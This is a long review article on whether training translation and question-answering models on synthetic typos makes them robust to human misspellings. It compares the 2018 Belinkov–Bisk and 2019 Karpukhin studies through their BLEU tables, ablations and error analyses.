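# Does training on synthetic text noise make models robust to natural noise? The conflicting evidence from machine translation and question answering

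## Text noise and how models are trained on it

In research on language models, noise means departures from clean, standard writing, such as typos, misspellings and speech recognition errors. Models learn mostly from edited text, and their output tends to get worse when the input contains such errors. One remedy is noise training, in which a program deliberately corrupts the training text and the model has to produce the output that belonged to the clean version. The method is attractive largely because a few lines of code can misspell any amount of text. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that real errors, by contrast, take a lot of work to collect and vary with the writer and the period.

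Researchers disagree about whether training on synthetic noise prepares a model for natural noise. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) reported that models whose only training noise was synthetic still translated human misspellings badly. Karpukhin and colleagues tried a different mixture of synthetic noise and reported substantial gains. Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, and Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, also reported gains in question answering.

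### One question in four versions

The table shows one question in clean form and with three kinds of error. The re-inserted error is made up for illustration, and the other lines come from Ravichander and colleagues.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | What has a Lama determined to do? |
| Letter changes by a program | Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do? |
| Re-inserted human error | What has a Lama determind to do? |
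| Retyped by a person | WHat has a Lama determied to do? |

Letter changes made by a program are called synthetic noise. Here the program picked each word with a probability of 25% and replaced one of its letters with a neighbour on the same keyboard row. Belinkov and Bisk's programs turn *noise* into *nosie* (two neighbouring letters swapped), *nisoe* (the middle letters shuffled), *iones* (all letters shuffled) or *noide* (one letter replaced with an adjacent key). Karpukhin and colleagues delete, insert or substitute a single letter, or swap two neighbouring ones, so that *whale* becomes *whle*, *wxhale*, *whalz* or *wahle*.

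Re-inserted human errors come from a look-up table of misspellings that people have made. Belinkov and Bisk built their table from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays. Wherever the table had an entry for a word in the text, their program replaced the word with one of the recorded errors. Because people made the errors but a program placed them, some authors call this noise natural and others call it synthetic.

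The last line of the table comes from one of three people who retyped the questions. They could see the original but not their own typing, so they could not correct their mistakes. The line has a stray capital and a missing *n*, natural errors that the neighbouring-key program could not have produced because it only replaces one letter with another.

### Two tasks and their scores

In machine translation the model receives a sentence in one language and writes it out in another. Researchers usually compare the output with a human translation by means of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. BLEU looks at the single words of the output and at its runs of two, three and four words, and asks what fraction of each also occurs in the human reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and marks down outputs that are shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "she posted the letter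 on Monday morning" and the model writes "she sent the letter on Monday morning". Six of the seven words match, four of the six pairs, three of the five triples and two of the four longer runs:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \left(\tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{4}{6} \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{2}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 64$$

A single harmless synonym has lowered a sentence's BLEU score by 36 points. Studies compute BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of these distortions. Even good systems score far below 100. On clean text, the main systems in the two translation studies scored between about 26 and 43.

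The question-answering studies mostly use SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The model receives a passage from Wikipedia and a question, and has to mark the stretch of the passage that answers it. The score here is F1, which measures how far the words of the predicted answer overlap with those of the correct one. If the correct answer is "Pope Gregory XIII" and the model marks "Gregory XIII", every word it marked is right (a precision of 1) and it found two of the three words (a recall of 2/3). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

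$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}} = 0.8$$

or 80 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Noise can enter this task by either door. Ravichander and colleagues corrupted the questions and left the passages alone; Wu and colleagues did the reverse. Some studies report what noise training wins back in points and others as a share of the points lost, and the two can leave quite different impressions.

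### How a typo reaches the model

A tokenizer first cuts the text into units from a fixed vocabulary and gives each unit a number. The model uses that number to look up a vector, and these vectors are its input (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). The harm a typo does depends on the size of the units.

When a model uses whole words as units, a misspelling is not in its vocabulary. The system replaces it with a placeholder for "unknown word", and the model loses whatever clues the spelling still gave about the intended word.

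Most current models use subwords, which are fragments of words. Byte-pair encoding, one common way to build a subword vocabulary, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, so common words end up as one unit and rare words as several. Misspelt words are usually rare, so they get split too. *Determined* might be a single unit with a well-trained vector, while *determied* is split into fragments whose vectors were trained on quite different words. But Altıntaş and colleagues note that a vocabulary built from web text may well contain *teh* as a single unit, because so many people type it.

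Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much noise changes the token sequence across five families of tokenizers. With a tenth of the letters or words corrupted, changing one letter altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. But for the same number of altered tokens, a word-level change shifted the model's internal representation about three times as far as a letter-level one, so losing a word still disrupts the model more than having it broken up.

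Splitting text into unfamiliar tokens can hurt a model's performance even when the spelling is correct. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models with only pre-training could not coherently continue correctly spelt text that had been split into single characters, but instruction-tuned models could. So part of the damage from a typo comes from the changed segmentation rather than from the information lost with the wrong letter, and further training can repair that part.

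A character CNN avoids the vocabulary problem by building each word's vector from its letters. In Belinkov and Bisk's version, every letter becomes a list of 25 numbers. A filter, which is a learned pattern of weights six letters wide, slides along the word and produces a value at each position, and the network keeps only the highest. A thousand filters produce the thousand numbers that represent the word. *Determined* contains five runs of six letters: *determ*, *etermi*, *termin*, *ermine* and *rmined*. The misspelling *determied* contains only the first two. Filters that learned to respond to the other three no longer have a match, and Karpukhin and colleagues warn that the resulting vector can be radically different from the clean word's. They add that deletions and insertions cause these encoders a separate problem, because they change the distances between letter groups and the length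 of the word.

Models that read text in still smaller units lose less accuracy when the text is noisy. Tao and colleagues gave four models the same further training and then replaced a tenth of the letters in a sentence-similarity test. The model that reads single characters kept 70% of its clean score, while the three subword models kept 49 to 55%. *KOMBO* (2026) reports that performance in Korean falls steeply for models with large units and gently for models that read characters or parts of characters. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger language models also kept more of their accuracy as typos accumulated, though they still lost some.

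### Training on corrupted text

Noise training alters one step of ordinary training. Take an input *x* and its correct output *y*, for instance a German sentence and its English translation. Draw a corruption *T* at random, which settles which words to hit, with what operation and at which letter. Apply it, and give the model *T(x)* instead of *x*. Compare the model's prediction with the original *y*, which nobody has touched, and adjust the weights so that the error shrinks. Then go on to the next pair. As a formula:

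$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim \mathcal{N}} \big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y\big) \big]$$

Here *f* is the model with weights *θ*, *ℓ* is the loss (a number that grows with the error of the prediction), *D* is the training data, and 𝔼 is an average. The noise distribution 𝒩 gives the possible corruptions and how often each occurs. Karpukhin and colleagues leave a word unchanged with a probability of 60% and apply a deletion, insertion, substitution or swap with a probability of 10% each. According to their preprint, single-character tokens stay unchanged, and swaps do not move the first or last letter of a word.

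Keeping *y* fixed assumes that the corruption has not changed the right answer. This assumption is nearly always safe for a stray letter, though a swap can turn *form* into *from*. In question answering, a change to the passage could also remove the words that the model is supposed to mark.

The formula leaves room for the clean text to survive or to disappear. Belinkov and Bisk replaced it: their noisy training set had exactly as many sentences as the original, and every one had gone through the program. In the set with swapped letters, the program altered every word of four letters or more, so the model hardly ever saw a longer word in its correct form. Ravichander and colleagues instead used augmentation, which means that they added the corrupted questions to the roughly 90,000 clean ones and trained on both. The objective then becomes a weighted sum,

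$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(T(x)), y)\big]$$

with *λ* equal to one half if there is one noisy copy for each clean original.

The recipe of Karpukhin and colleagues fits neither description well. Each word independently has a 60% chance of staying clean, so the chance that twenty words in a row all stay clean is 0.6 to the power of 20, or about one in 27,000. Their model was therefore trained on many correctly spelt words but almost no long sentences that were correctly spelt throughout.

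The other choice is when to run the program. Belinkov and Bisk ran it once for each kind of noise and stored the result, so each sentence had the same misspellings in every pass through the training data. Karpukhin and colleagues drew new noise at every pass. In the formula, a stored set replaces the average over *T* with a single draw for each sentence. A large enough network can memorise those particular misspellings. Memorising is much harder when *whale* becomes *whle* in one pass and *wxhale* in the next, so redrawn noise should push the model to generalise more, whatever the operations are.

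### Two expectations about transfer

It is not obvious why training on synthetic noise such as *wxhale* should help a model handle human misspellings. This would require transfer, meaning improvement on a kind of noise that was absent from training. An older result about numbers gives one reason to hope for it.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered networks whose input is a list of numbers, and added to it a small random vector *ξ*. The components of *ξ* average zero, do not correlate with one another and have variance *η*². For a network with one input and one weight, *f(x) = wx*, the effect on the squared error takes a single line:

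$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w(x+\xi) - y\big)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 w^2$$

The cross term drops out because *ξ* averages zero. What remains is the ordinary error plus a charge on *w*, the steepness of the function. Bishop obtained the general version by expanding *f(x + ξ)* as a Taylor series around *x*:

$$E_{\text{noisy}} \approx E_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

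The sums run over the outputs *k* and the inputs *i*. The expansion also contains a term with second derivatives, but Bishop showed that for a sufficiently flexible network this term vanishes, to this order of approximation, at the minimum of the error. Training with small noise therefore amounts to training without noise but with a smoothness penalty. This penalty is a regulariser, which discourages the network from fitting the training examples with functions that bend sharply around them.

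The penalty in that formula depends on the noise only through its variance. Two quite different noise distributions with the same small variance therefore produce the same penalty, and a function that is flat around its training points changes little under any small disturbance, including kinds not used in training. If text behaved like this, the choice of training noise would hardly matter for transfer.

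But text cannot be disturbed slightly, because there is no small step from one letter to another. Without small steps there is no Taylor series to expand, and "noise that averages zero" has no obvious meaning for a string. Looking at the vectors that the letters turn into doesn't help. One wrong letter can replace a subword's vector with two or three unrelated ones, a large jump whose direction depends on the kind of error. So the details that drop out of Bishop's formula may well matter for text. Karpukhin and colleagues cite his result as background and describe their own method as similar in spirit to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of damaged words may come to rely less on any single run of letters. This is a reasonable hope, but it rests on an analogy rather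 than a proof.

The rival expectation is that the model learns to undo only the corruptions it saw. A model trained on swapped letters would get better at reading swapped letters but not at reading other kinds of errors. Belinkov and Bisk considered both ideas before they ran their experiments. In their background section, they mention noise as a form of regularisation and warn that training on corrupted examples is sensitive to the type of corruption.

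If noise acts as a general regulariser, a model trained on one kind should improve on others too, including human errors, and the amount and variety of noise should matter more than the exact operations. If the model only learns to repair the kinds of errors it was trained on, it should improve a lot on human slips that the program also produces, and hardly at all where people misspell by ear, choose the wrong word ending or abbreviate. Training on a single operation should then leave the model about as vulnerable to the others as before. An intermediate outcome is also quite possible, with some general benefit and a much larger one where human and synthetic errors coincide.

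Recent measurements by Tao and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether training on one kind of noise protects against another. They trained two versions of BERT, a model that had already learned from large amounts of general text, to judge how similar sentences are, and put letter noise into half of one version's training pairs. With a tenth of the letters replaced, that version kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the other, but the benefit did not extend to missing words. In larger language models, the benefit carried over much more between kinds of noise. Further training on text with word-level noise reduced the effect of letter noise about as much as training on letter noise did. In both cases, the average distance between the model's next-word predictions on clean and corrupted text fell from 0.30 to 0.17. That distance measures how much the predictions change, not whether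 they are right. A program generated all of the noise, so the results concern transfer between synthetic kinds of noise and are only indirect evidence about human error.

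## The case that synthetic noise does not help: the 2018 translation study

The main evidence that synthetic noise does not prepare a model for human errors is an experiment that Belinkov and Bisk presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. They trained copies of one translation model on different kinds of noise and tested each copy on every kind, including human misspellings. The copies trained only on synthetic noise handled the misspellings about as badly as a copy trained on clean text.

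### Languages, systems and noise

The study used transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, paired with English translations. The training sets had 235,000 sentences for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech, and the test sets had about 800, 1,400 and 1,000, respectively.

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems. They used two ready-made ones, for German and Czech only: char2char, which reads and writes single characters, and Nematus, which works with subwords. They trained the third themselves, a character CNN that writes the English in whole words, on the talks in all three languages. They trained only the character CNN and a simplified variant of it on noisy text, so their conclusions about noise training concern models that build words from letters.

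The four programs that generated the synthetic noise misspell *noise* as *nosie* (Swap), *nisoe* (Middle Random), *iones* (Fully Random) and *noide* (Keyboard). They alter every word, except that Swap and Middle Random skip words of fewer than four letters. Even a careless typist produces far less noise than this. None of the programs changes the number of letters in a word.

Belinkov and Bisk had no translated text that still contained its writers' mistakes, so they took the human errors from look-up tables. The French table came from corrections to Wikipedia articles, mostly of accents, wrongly chosen homophones and verb endings. The German table combined Wikipedia revisions with the writing of language learners. The Czech table came from essays by non-native speakers, who confused consonants such as *z* and *s*, chose wrong endings and used colloquial forms.

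| Source language | Words with recorded errors | Errors per word | Share of test words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65,156 | 2.7 | 41% |
| German | 1,344 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Czech | 6,036 | 2.6 | 51% |

If a word had several recorded errors, the program picked one at random. The German table covers 40% of the text with so few entries because it contains many short, common words. It covers only 25% of words longer than four letters. Belinkov and Bisk call the noise produced this way natural, while Ravichander and colleagues count it as synthetic.

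### The damage to models trained on clean text

Trained on clean text, the character CNN scored 42.54 BLEU on clean French and 17.42 on French with human errors. Its score fell from 34.79 to 14.02 in German and from 25.99 to 10.20 in Czech. The two ready-made systems did no better, scoring between 26 and 34 on clean text and between 10.7 and 12.7 on human errors.

Synthetic noise lowered the scores even further than human errors did. On French, the character CNN scored 10.52 with swapped letters, 8.26 with keyboard typos and 1.71 when the letters of each word were fully shuffled. But more than half of the French words in the human-error test had no error, so the gap does not show that human errors are easier for the model to handle than synthetic ones.

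A spelling checker, though designed for human errors, left most of the damage from misspellings in place. Belinkov and Bisk ran the misspelt text through Google Translate, then corrected the spelling in the original with Google's checker, always accepting the first suggestion, and translated it again. In French, the misspellings had lowered the score from 43.3 to 16.7, and the corrections raised it to 21.4. In German, the score had fallen from 38.7 to 18.6, and the corrections raised it to 25.0. In Czech, the corrections lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because the checker often offered many possible word forms and the first was not the right one.

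### Training on one noise and testing on another

Each noise-trained model saw corrupted text only, and for mixtures the program picked one of the noise types at random for each sentence. These are the character CNN's BLEU scores for French:

| Trained on | Clean test | Swap | Fully Random | Keyboard | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
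| Fully Random | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Fully Random + Keyboard | 39.23 | 38.85 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Human errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Fully Random + Keyboard + human errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Noise training works when the test noise matches the training noise. Training on keyboard typos raised the score on them from 8.26 to 38.88, not far below the score on clean text. So the method's failure on natural noise was not due to a network that was too small or noise that was too heavy to learn from.

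But the improvement hardly carried over to other kinds of noise. Keyboard training barely changed the score on swapped letters (10.56 against 10.52), and training on shuffled words lowered the score on keyboard typos from 8.26 to 3.11. The one clear case of transfer was from harder to easier shuffling. A model trained on fully shuffled words could also translate text with swapped letters, a milder form of shuffling, but a model trained on swaps scored only 2.72 on full shuffles. If noise acted as a general regulariser, keyboard training should have helped at least a little with swaps.

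Belinkov and Bisk contrast this with human readers. They gave a German speaker a sentence whose words had their middle letters shuffled. The speaker translated the sentence without trouble, despite never having seen the well-known internet joke it came from.

An earlier paper partly supports this picture of narrow learning. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) trained models on swapped letters, scrambled words and random letter replacements. Belinkov and Bisk say that paper shows similar trends to theirs. Karpukhin and colleagues later cited both papers as evidence that noise training had helped only with exactly the kind of noise used in training, and had worsened performance on clean text.

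Heigold and colleagues report more encouraging results, some of them from morphological tagging, in which a model labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical form. In that task, training on swapped letters raised accuracy on scrambled words by about ten points, and training on random replacements helped with both swaps and scrambles. But training on swaps slightly reduced accuracy on random replacements, so transfer depended on which noise the model was trained on and which it was tested on.

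Heigold and colleagues also translated from German to English. They continued training their clean model on a mixture in which half of the sentences were clean and the rest had one of the three kinds of noise. The model that read characters improved from 21.7 to 27.1 BLEU on randomly replaced letters and from 5.4 to 20.0 on scrambled words, while its score on clean text fell only from 30.7 to 30.6. A subword model lost 1.2 points on clean text. Every kind of noise in the translation test was also in the training mixture, so that part of the study cannot show transfer to unseen kinds of noise. Programs produced all the noise, so the study provides no evidence about human errors in either task, and Heigold and colleagues name tests on real user input as future work.

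### The results on human errors

The human-error test is the one that matters for the disagreement. These are the character CNN's scores in all three languages:

| Trained on | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 17.42 | 14.02 | 10.20 |
| Swap | 16.43 | 13.37 | 9.03 |
| Middle Random | 18.22 | 14.43 | 9.54 |
| Fully Random | 16.63 | 14.47 | 8.10 |
| Keyboard | 16.86 | 13.88 | 10.16 |
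| Fully Random + Keyboard | 18.71 | 15.59 | 8.72 |
| Human errors | 36.00 | 34.59 | 21.64 |

Of the fifteen results for models trained only on synthetic noise, five are better than the results for clean training and ten are worse. The largest gain is 1.57 points and the largest loss is 2.10. Belinkov and Bisk give one score for each condition, with no margin of error, and the test sets are small, so many of these differences may be due to chance.

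"Synthetic noise does not help" is therefore shorthand for small changes in both directions. Belinkov and Bisk write that none of these models performed well on natural noise, which describes how well the models scored rather than how much they changed. Training on a mixture of full shuffles and keyboard typos gave the best results of the synthetic conditions in French and German, which could be a faint sign that variety in the training noise helps. But the mixture recovered only about 5% of the points lost to human errors in French and 8% in German, and it made the Czech results worse. Training on human errors recovered 74% in French, 99% in German and 72% in Czech.

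These results are hard to attribute to the models learning too little from the synthetic noise. The French model trained on shuffles and keyboard typos scored above 38 on clean text and on all four synthetic noises, but 18.71 on human errors. It could translate the correctly spelt words in the human-error test, and even words with every letter out of place, but not ordinary misspellings.

Belinkov and Bisk also tried to build robustness into the model itself. Their simplified variant, meanChar, represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors, so shuffling the letters does not change the result. Trained on clean text, it scored 34.26 on French whether or not the letters were shuffled, but only 12.58 on French with human errors. Training on synthetic keyboard typos raised the score on human errors slightly in French, to 13.16, but lowered it in German from 9.41 to 4.45.

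These meanChar results deserve little weight, because training seems to have been unstable. For meanChar, a shuffled sentence is identical to a clean one, so a mixture of shuffled sentences and sentences with keyboard typos is in effect half clean text. Training on that mixture lowered the score on clean French from 34.26 to 13.60, although the clean half should have been enough for a much higher score.

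### Why human errors were different

Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 errors from the German data by hand to find out what the programs had missed. They attributed 34% to the sound of the language, such as *Tud* for *Tut* (a final *t* and a final *d* sound alike in German) or *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*. Another 32% were omitted letters, such as *erfaren* for *erfahren*. The rest included wrong verb endings, inserted letters and swapped letters (*Eltren* for *Eltern*).

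Their Swap program can produce *Eltren*, but none of their programs can produce *erfaren*, because none removes a letter. By this count, about two thirds of the errors fall into groups that the synthetic noise was not designed to imitate. Shuffling letters does not teach a model about homophones or wrong endings. With only 40 examples, each percentage could easily be off by 15 points, but the French and Czech errors show a similar pattern.

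Belinkov and Bisk concluded that good synthetic errors will probably require knowledge of phonetics and grammar. Their examples support a simpler conclusion at least as well, that the synthetic noise needed other simple errors, such as missing letters. Deleting random letters requires no knowledge of phonetics, yet it could produce some of the errors they classed as phonetic: *Trozdem* lacks a *t*, and *gekrigt* for *gekriegt* lacks an *e*. The error analysis therefore explains why these four kinds of noise failed, but not why every simple kind would. Karpukhin and colleagues later included deletions and insertions and reported large gains.

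A second analysis looked inside the character CNN. A filter six letters wide has six weights for each of the 25 numbers that describe a letter. If the six weights are equal, the filter simply adds up the letters and ignores their order. If they differ, the filter responds to particular letters in particular places. Belinkov and Bisk therefore measured how much the six weights vary and averaged this over all filters:

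$$v_d = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{f=1}^{1000} \operatorname{Var}\big(w_{f,d,1},\, \ldots,\, w_{f,d,6}\big), \qquad d = 1, \ldots, 25$$

Here *w* with indices *f*, *d* and *p* is the weight that filter *f* gives to the *d*th number representing the letter in position *p*. After training on fully shuffled words, all 25 averages were very small, which means the network had learned something close to meanChar. The averages were large after training on keyboard typos or human errors, and in between after training on all three kinds of noise together.

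This fits the transfer results rather well. In shuffled text, letter order carries no information, so the network learns to ignore it. But most human misspellings keep the remaining letters in order, so a model that ignores order loses one of the best clues to the intended word. Training on keyboard typos keeps the model sensitive to order, but prepares its filters only for misspellings that don't change a word's length.

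Belinkov and Bisk also speculated that one network can cope with several kinds of noise at once because different filters specialise in different kinds. Their measurement can't confirm this, because an average in the middle could come from two groups of specialised filters or from a thousand unspecialised filters with intermediate values.

### The mixture that included human errors

The model trained on full shuffles, keyboard typos and human errors together had the best average over all six tests in every language. This result supports Belinkov and Bisk's claim that a character CNN can learn to handle several kinds of noise at once, but it is not evidence that mixing noises produces general robustness.

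In French, the three-way mixture and the mixture without human errors had almost the same average, 35.70 and 35.51. The mixture without human errors was better on clean text and the four synthetic noises, with a mean of 38.9 against 36.5, but on human errors it scored 18.71 against the three-way mixture's 31.77. German shows the same pattern, with a wider gap between the overall averages. So does Czech, except that the three-way mixture was also slightly better on swapped letters. The three-way mixture was best on average because a third of its training sentences contained human errors, which the others were not trained on.

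### The shared error table

The large gains from training on human errors need closer scrutiny because Belinkov and Bisk used the same table of errors for training and testing. A French word in the table has 2.7 recorded misspellings on average. If a word has three misspellings and occurs ten times in the training text, with the program picking one of the three at random each time, the chance that a particular misspelling never appears is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. Common words occur far more often. By the end of training, the model had probably seen nearly every misspelling of common words in the test, paired with the correct translation.

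The scores on clean text suggest that the models trained on human errors learned the misspellings as vocabulary. The French model scored 36.00 on misspelt text but only 28.77 on clean text. The German scores were 34.59 and 25.79, and the Czech scores were 21.64 and 18.04. A model that had learned to handle misspellings in general should translate correct text at least as well. But the program had replaced every word that had an entry, so the models hardly ever saw those words spelt correctly. In effect, each model learned a respelt language and was tested on that same language. The German model did almost exactly as well on respelt text as the clean-trained model did on ordinary German (34.59 against 34.79).

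Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge in a footnote that some of the same replacements inevitably occur in both training and test text. They report that they checked the share of test words that the model had not seen in training. Compared with clean text, this share was higher for all the synthetic noises and about the same for human errors.

The check rules out that replacing words made the test easier than the clean one by leaving fewer unfamiliar words in it. The model may still have seen the misspellings before. If anything, the check supports this suspicion, because many new misspellings should have raised the share of unseen words well above the clean level, as synthetic noise did. The check also makes the matched synthetic results look more impressive. A model trained on shuffled words was tested on more unfamiliar spellings and still scored 39.73, so it must have learned something that applied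 to new shuffles.

The comparison between 36.00 and 18.71 is therefore unfair. The first model had very probably seen most of the test misspellings, while the second had seen few, so we can't conclude from the gap that human errors are better training material than synthetic ones. A fair comparison would split the recorded errors in two, train on one part and test on the other.

Karpukhin and colleagues trained their own model on one part of the human errors and tested it on the other part. They found that this worked much like training with no noise, and suggest that the typos may not have been varied enough to make the model generalise. They give no scores for this experiment and their model has a different architecture, so it is weak evidence about the 2018 numbers. It does not affect the fifteen synthetic results, because none of those models had trained on the error table. But if training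 on some human misspellings did not prepare a model for others, Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise may have failed because its range was too narrow, rather than because a program made it.

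## The case that the right mixture of synthetic noise helps: the 2019 translation study

Karpukhin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained on a different set of simple errors and got the opposite result. They translated the same TED talks into English and took their human errors from similar sources. At the heaviest noise level, a model trained with only random letter edits as noise recovered between a fifth and a half of the BLEU points that the clean-trained model lost to misspellings.

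The study appeared as a preprint in February 2019 and as a final paper in November, at a workshop on noisy user-generated text. The scores that appear in both versions match. The final paper drops the lightest noise level and adds a count of the human errors that the synthetic edits can reproduce.

### The recipe at work

Take the German sentence *Der alte Mann wohnt seit Jahren allein in dem Haus* ("The old man has lived alone in the house for years"). Each of the ten words has a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of each type of edit, so on average the program changes four of them. One pass through the training data might produce

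*Der ate Mann wohknt seit Jahern allein in dem Hars*

with one edit of each type, and the next pass might produce

*Der alte Mnn wohnt siet Jahren alleqin in dem Haus*

with a deletion, a swap and an insertion. The model has to produce the same English sentence both times. Human errors appear only in the test, and the validation data, which researchers use to monitor training, stay clean.

The model is a Transformer, a network in which each word's representation draws directly on those of all the other words in the sentence. Its input layer is a character CNN, as in the 2018 study.

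### Results by noise level

At test time, the program selected each word with a probability of 6.25%, 25% or 100%, and misspelt it if the error table had an entry for it. The table below gives the share of words it misspelt. The rows for the lightest noise come from the preprint.

| Language | Misspelt test words | Clean training | Noise training | Change | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
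| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 | |
| | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 | 15% |
| | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 | 54% |
| | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 | 50% |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 | |
| | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 | 51% |
| | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 | 39% |
| | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 | 28% |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 | |
| | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 | none |
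| | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 | 19% |
| | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 | 21% |

Karpukhin and colleagues report a single score for each condition, so the smallest changes could easily be due to chance, but the gains of 8 points for French and 11 for German are much too large for that.

How much these gains matter in practice depends on how many errors people make. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) collected texts that annotators had corrected by hand and counted the words changed. The annotators changed about 6% of words in texts by Czech school pupils, 16% in Czech web discussions and 22% in essays by people learning Czech. These figures include grammar and punctuation corrections, so the rates for spelling errors alone are lower. The middle rows of the table, where the gains are 0.6 to 3.6 points, are therefore a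 better guide to most real writing than the bottom rows.

Noise training had little effect on clean-text scores. German lost 0.67 points and Czech 0.39, while French gained 0.33. The models that Belinkov and Bisk trained only on synthetic noise lost between 0.1 and 4.5 points. If we interpolate linearly between neighbouring rows of the table, noise training starts to improve scores at about 2% misspelt words in both German and Czech. Náplava and colleagues found a similar threshold with their own noise. Across three tasks, including translation, their noise-trained models overtook the clean-trained ones at error rates of up to 5%.

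### Which operations did the work

Karpukhin and colleagues then ran an ablation, training models first with a single operation, applied to 10% of the words, and then with the full mixture minus one operation. The scores are for German with the maximum number of human errors, where clean training gives 12.49 and the full mixture gives 23.34. The second column gives their count of the human errors that a single edit of that type can produce.

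| Operation | Share of human errors | This operation only | Change from clean training | Mixture without it | Change from full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 16.6% | 17.39 | +4.90 | 14.96 | −8.38 |
| Insertion | 26.5% | 15.00 | +2.51 | 18.81 | −4.53 |
| Substitution | 17.0% | 11.99 | −0.50 | 20.23 | −3.11 |
| Swap | 6.0% | 14.04 | +1.55 | 23.07 | −0.27 |

Deletion matters most on both measures, followed by insertion. Karpukhin and colleagues say French and Czech show the same trend, but give no scores for them.

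The mixture without deletion contains three operations and alters about three times as many words as training with insertion alone, yet it scores no better (14.96 against 15.00). So adding more noise, or more kinds of noise, does not help by itself.

The results for substitution are harder to interpret. Training with substitutions alone produced a slightly worse model than training on clean text, but removing them from the mixture lowered the score by 3.11 points. Perhaps substitutions only become useful once the model can handle missing and extra letters. This is a guess, since there was only one training run per condition.

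### Why missing and extra letters might matter

Karpukhin and colleagues offer an explanation in the preprint that they leave out of the final paper. They conjecture that training on deletions and insertions makes the character CNN less sensitive to letters that have moved.

To see how this might work, take a filter that has learned to respond to the six letters *termin* in *determined*. These are the best matches it can find in four misspellings:

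| Misspelling | Best window | Letters in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: *detexmined* | *texmin* | 5 of 6 |
| Swap: *detemrined* | *temrin* | 4 of 6 |
| Deletion: *detemined* | *etemin* | 3 of 6 |
| Insertion: *deterxmined* | *terxmi* | 3 of 6 |

A substitution changes one position and leaves the rest aligned. A deletion or insertion shifts all the letters on one side of the error, so the filter can match the letters before the error or after it, but not both. Real filters compute weighted sums instead of looking for exact matches, but a shift misaligns their inputs in the same way. A model trained only on substitutions and swaps gets little training signal for learning patterns that still match after a shift. Belinkov and Bisk examined their own model's filters, but nobody has examined those of the 2019 model to see whether they learned such patterns.

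A simpler explanation is that random deletions often reproduce the actual human error. *Erfahren* has eight letters, so the program deletes the *h* in one of every 80 occurrences (10% times one eighth). If the word occurs 2,000 times during training, *erfaren*, a misspelling that Belinkov and Bisk found in their German data, appears about 25 times. A particular substitution is much rarer, at about once in 2,000 occurrences, because the program can replace any of the eight letters with any of 25 others.

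This would explain the poor results for Czech. Single substitutions account for 41.7% of the Czech errors, and many are specific confusions, such as *z* for *s*, that a program choosing letters at random will seldom produce. Karpukhin and colleagues also suspect that random substitutions imitate real ones badly, and suggest that a better-informed program may be necessary. On this point they are close to Belinkov and Bisk, who had called for more linguistic knowledge in synthetic noise.

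But insertions fit this explanation less well. With nine possible places and 26 letters, a particular insertion is as rare as a particular substitution, yet training on insertions helped and training on substitutions did not. This favours the conjecture about shifted letters, although part of the difference may be that insertions are more common among the German errors.

### Transfer or overlap

The improvement on human errors may not be transfer, because a model that had learned to cope only with single-letter edits could have produced the same results. A single edit of one of the four types can produce 66% of the German errors, 36% of the French and 55% of the Czech. The model recovered a smaller share of the lost points in each language, at 50%, 28% and 21% respectively.

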